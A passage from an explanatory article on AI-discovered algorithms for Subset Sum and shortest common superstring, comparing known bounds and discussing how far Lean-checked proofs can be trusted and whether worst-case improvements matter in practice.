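However, some surviving pairs reach the target but aren't solutions, because a + b contains a −1 or a 2. To exclude them, the algorithm treats b as a pattern that a must match. A −1 in b requires a 1 in a, a 1 requires a 0, and a 0 allows either. Searching a collection for entries that match such patterns is called partial match, and Ye and Li found a slightly faster way to do it for the patterns they need. If too many subsets in the first third have the same sum, the random filter works badly, but an older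 algorithm that uses repeated sums is fast enough.

The table compares the bounds for 100 numbers, ignoring constant factors.

| Algorithm | Bound on steps | Steps for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trying all subsets | 2ⁿ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| Meet in the middle (1974) | 2^(n/2) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | 2^(n/2)/n^0.5023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ye and Li (2026) | 2^(n/2 − n/450,000) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
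| OpenAI (2026) | 2^(0.49n) | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |

At this size, the 2023 bound is still the lowest. OpenAI's bound becomes lower than it at about 440 numbers, where both are around 2²¹⁶ steps, far more than any computer could carry out. The new exponent matters for theory because it shows that n/2 was not a natural limit, but it does not yet let anyone solve larger instances.

### A factor of two for superstrings

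The shortest common superstring problem is to find the shortest text that contains every string on a list. It arises in data compression and in assembling a genome from short overlapping pieces. The problem is NP-hard even for strings of length three. If P ≠ NP, polynomial-time algorithms cannot guarantee approximation ratios arbitrarily close to 1.

A greedy algorithm for the shortest common superstring problem repeatedly merges the two strings with the largest overlap. Given cababab, bababa and abababc, it first merges cababab and abababc, which overlap by six letters, into cabababc. The remaining string, bababa, overlaps with neither end, so the result has 14 letters. The shortest superstring, cababababc, has 10. Longer strings with the same pattern bring the ratio of the greedy length to the shortest length closer to 2. Nikolaev (2024), in *Greedy Conjecture for the Shortest Common Superstring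 Problem and its Strengthenings*, notes that the conjecture that this ratio never exceeds 2 had been open for more than thirty years.

The first algorithm with a constant ratio, from 1991, guaranteed a ratio of 3. By 2023 the best ratio was 2.466. Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Tight Cycle-Cover Inequality for Shortest Common Superstring*, lowered it to 7/3 in August and also proved that the greedy algorithm has a ratio of at most 3. OpenAI's algorithm, published less than six weeks later, has a ratio of 2. This result does not by itself settle the greedy conjecture, which is only about the greedy algorithm.

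### What the proof covers

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or roughly 9%. It failed most of the time as a solver of mathematical problems, but this doesn't affect the algorithms it found. If the proof for superstrings is correct, the ratio of 2 holds for every list of strings, including lists unlike anything in the model's training data. The guarantee comes from the algorithm, which runs without the model. The model's computation is needed only once, to find the algorithm, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result.

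The guarantee depends on the proof. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results, and OpenAI promised to add more. According to the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Anyone who wants to rely on one of the two algorithms should therefore look for a Lean check of that result. For Subset Sum, the main conclusion has separate support because Ye and Li also prove an exponent below n/2.

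Even when Lean has checked a proof, the formal statement may differ from the intended theorem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. Such a mismatch is the same kind of error as the reversed knapsack constraint. For an algorithm, the formal statement has to define both the problem and what counts as a step. Szeider compared the Lean statement for OpenAI's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm with the intended result and found that it expresses that result. A program written from the paper can still contain mistakes.

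The 3-SAT algorithm is also the clearest case of a proved bound without practical use, because on any input that fits in a computer it is just exhaustive search. In *Galactus the Devourer*, Recht (2026) traces the difficulty of defining efficiency to Jack Edmonds, who in 1965 had an algorithm for pairing vertices in a graph but no word for what made it better than listing every possibility. He settled on "good". Recht thinks complexity theory has since become the prime example of a field whose researchers solve the puzzles their own models create and forget the original problem.

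That criticism applies less to the superstring algorithm, because its guarantee bounds the length of the answer for inputs of any size. But a better worst-case ratio does not mean shorter superstrings on real data, where the greedy algorithm may do as well or better.
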